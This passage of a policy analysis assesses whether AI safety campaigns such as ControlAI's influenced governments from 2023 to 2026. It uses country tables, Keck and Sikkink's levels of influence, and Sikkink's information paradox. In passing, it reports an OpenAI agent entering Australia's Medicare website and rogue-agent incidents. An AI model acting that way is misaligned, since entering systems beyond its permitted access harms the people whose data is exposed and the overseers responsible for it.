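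In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing good practice on testing, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Scientists from both countries had been discussing similar subjects at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, so some of the ideas may have come from there. But Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War, so the two governments didn't need a campaign to think of an incident channel.

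Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The agreement is therefore of little use to campaigners, who cannot quote its terms when they think a government has broken it.

### Countries with and without campaigns

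If campaigns influenced governments, governments should have responded more strongly where advocates were active. The table compares eight countries on two responses: support for the international call that Finland and Norway led in September, and a bill to ban superintelligence. "None known" means that ControlAI has not reported a campaign there, though other groups may have been active.

| Country | ControlAI campaign | Leader backed the September call | Bill to ban superintelligence |
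|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Finland | None known | Yes | None known |
| Norway | None known | Yes | None known |
| Australia | None known | Yes | None known |
| South Africa | None known | Yes | None known |

Both bills appeared in countries with a campaign, which fits the idea that prepared text affects what legislators propose. But chance could easily produce this pattern. If two of the eight countries were picked at random, both would be among the four with campaigns 21 per cent of the time (6 of 28 possible pairs). Google DeepMind is also based in Britain, and OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, so legislators in both countries had other reasons to take an interest.

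Among all 193 UN members, two of the four countries with campaigns supported the September call (50 per cent), compared with 20 of the other 189 (about 11 per cent). In the table, support looks higher among the countries without a known campaign (four of four), but only because those countries were included for supporting the call. The comparison across all members favours the campaigns, but ControlAI chose large, wealthy democracies, which might have been more likely to sign anyway.

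Governments also watch each other, so the eight countries are not independent tests. The safest conclusion is that a government can respond without a ControlAI campaign, as Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach already suggested.

A better study would choose countries before looking at their responses, match those with campaigns to similar countries without them, and count all advocacy groups, not only ControlAI. It would still have few cases, so comparing legislators within one country might work better. Some legislators received briefings before July 2026 and others didn't. A researcher could check whether those who did were more likely to support a bill later, controlling for party and earlier interest in AI.

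### How far the influence reached

The next table places the best-documented changes from 2023 to 2026 on Keck and Sikkink's five levels.

| Level | Change | Evidence that the network helped cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement; the Lords debated superintelligence | Strong: copied wording, and a peer's thanks to ControlAI |
| Official positions | Britain put AI safety on its G20 agenda; 22 leaders called for control of frontier AI | Limited: campaigners had asked for similar things, but so had others |
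| Procedures | Britain created a safety institute; the Accord provides for audits | Good for the institute's staffing and ideas; almost none for the Accord |
| Policy | The EU put duties on developers of general-purpose models | Fairly good for some provisions, though other groups also wanted them |
| Behaviour | Google named outside testers of Gemini 2.5 | Fairly good, but for one act of disclosure |

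The evidence becomes thin at the second level and is uneven after that. The EU AI Act is better documented than Britain's G20 plans because legislation leaves drafts and position papers, while a prime minister's change of emphasis may leave only a speech. On behaviour, which matters most to people worried about extinction, the evidence covers only one act of disclosure and does not show that a network caused a company to build its models differently.

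American politics may soon provide more evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". But the poll asked about AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which people can oppose because of electricity bills, water use or noise without having thought about superintelligence.

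Some new procedures are closer to what the network wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House group on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Moran, who co-sponsored the kill switch bill, is one of its chairs. Representative Lori Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. This is still influence on proposals rather than on law, because no general federal law on frontier AI has passed and Trump can veto one.

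### When success looks like failure

The number of AI incidents in the news rose in 2026, after several years of warnings, summits and new institutes, but this may not mean that the network failed. In *The Information Paradox*, Sikkink (2018) explains that activists who uncover more abuses can make the world seem to be getting worse, and researchers may then use the activists' own reports as evidence that activism does not work.

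Her main example is Brazil. On the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), Brazil averaged 3 in the last decade or so of military rule and the transition, and 4 under full democracy. Few experts on Brazil believe that abuses were worse under democracy. Early reports focused on the state's treatment of its political opponents, while later ones also covered police killings of criminal suspects and murders in land disputes. Researchers also had many more local groups to ask. The score therefore reflected both more information and a wider definition of abuse. When the political scientist Christopher Fariss corrected for changing standards, he found that countries that ratified the UN's torture convention had improved rather than worsened.

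The same thing has happened with AI to some extent. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported that an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare website in June, but the public learned of it only in late September. Counting incidents by the date of the news would make September look more dangerous than it was. Companies and journalists were also looking harder for incidents after Hugging Face, so they probably found some that would have passed unnoticed a year earlier.

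Standards have also risen. In 2025 PauseAI criticised Google for a late safety report. By the following autumn, Amodei and Altman were promising to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A company could therefore disclose more than before and still fall further short of what campaigners expected.

But Sikkink's argument explains only part of the rise. Hugging Face discovered the July attack without help from an advocacy network. The agents could also do things that earlier systems could not, so some of the increase in danger was almost certainly real. Activists in Brazil revealed abuses that had long existed, but new AI systems were creating new kinds of harm at the same time as people were getting better at noticing them.

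If a fall in incidents is treated as evidence that campaigners have made AI safer, and a rise as evidence that they have exposed the danger, no result could count against the campaigners. Researchers can avoid this by defining an incident in advance, recording both when each one happened and when it became public, and dividing the number of incidents by how much companies use their AI agents. With that last adjustment, ten incidents in a million runs would be a worse record than 20 in ten million.

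Researchers may soon need a measure that separates changes in reporting from changes in safety. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If Congress passed it, the official number of incidents would probably jump in the first year, even if companies were running their systems more safely.
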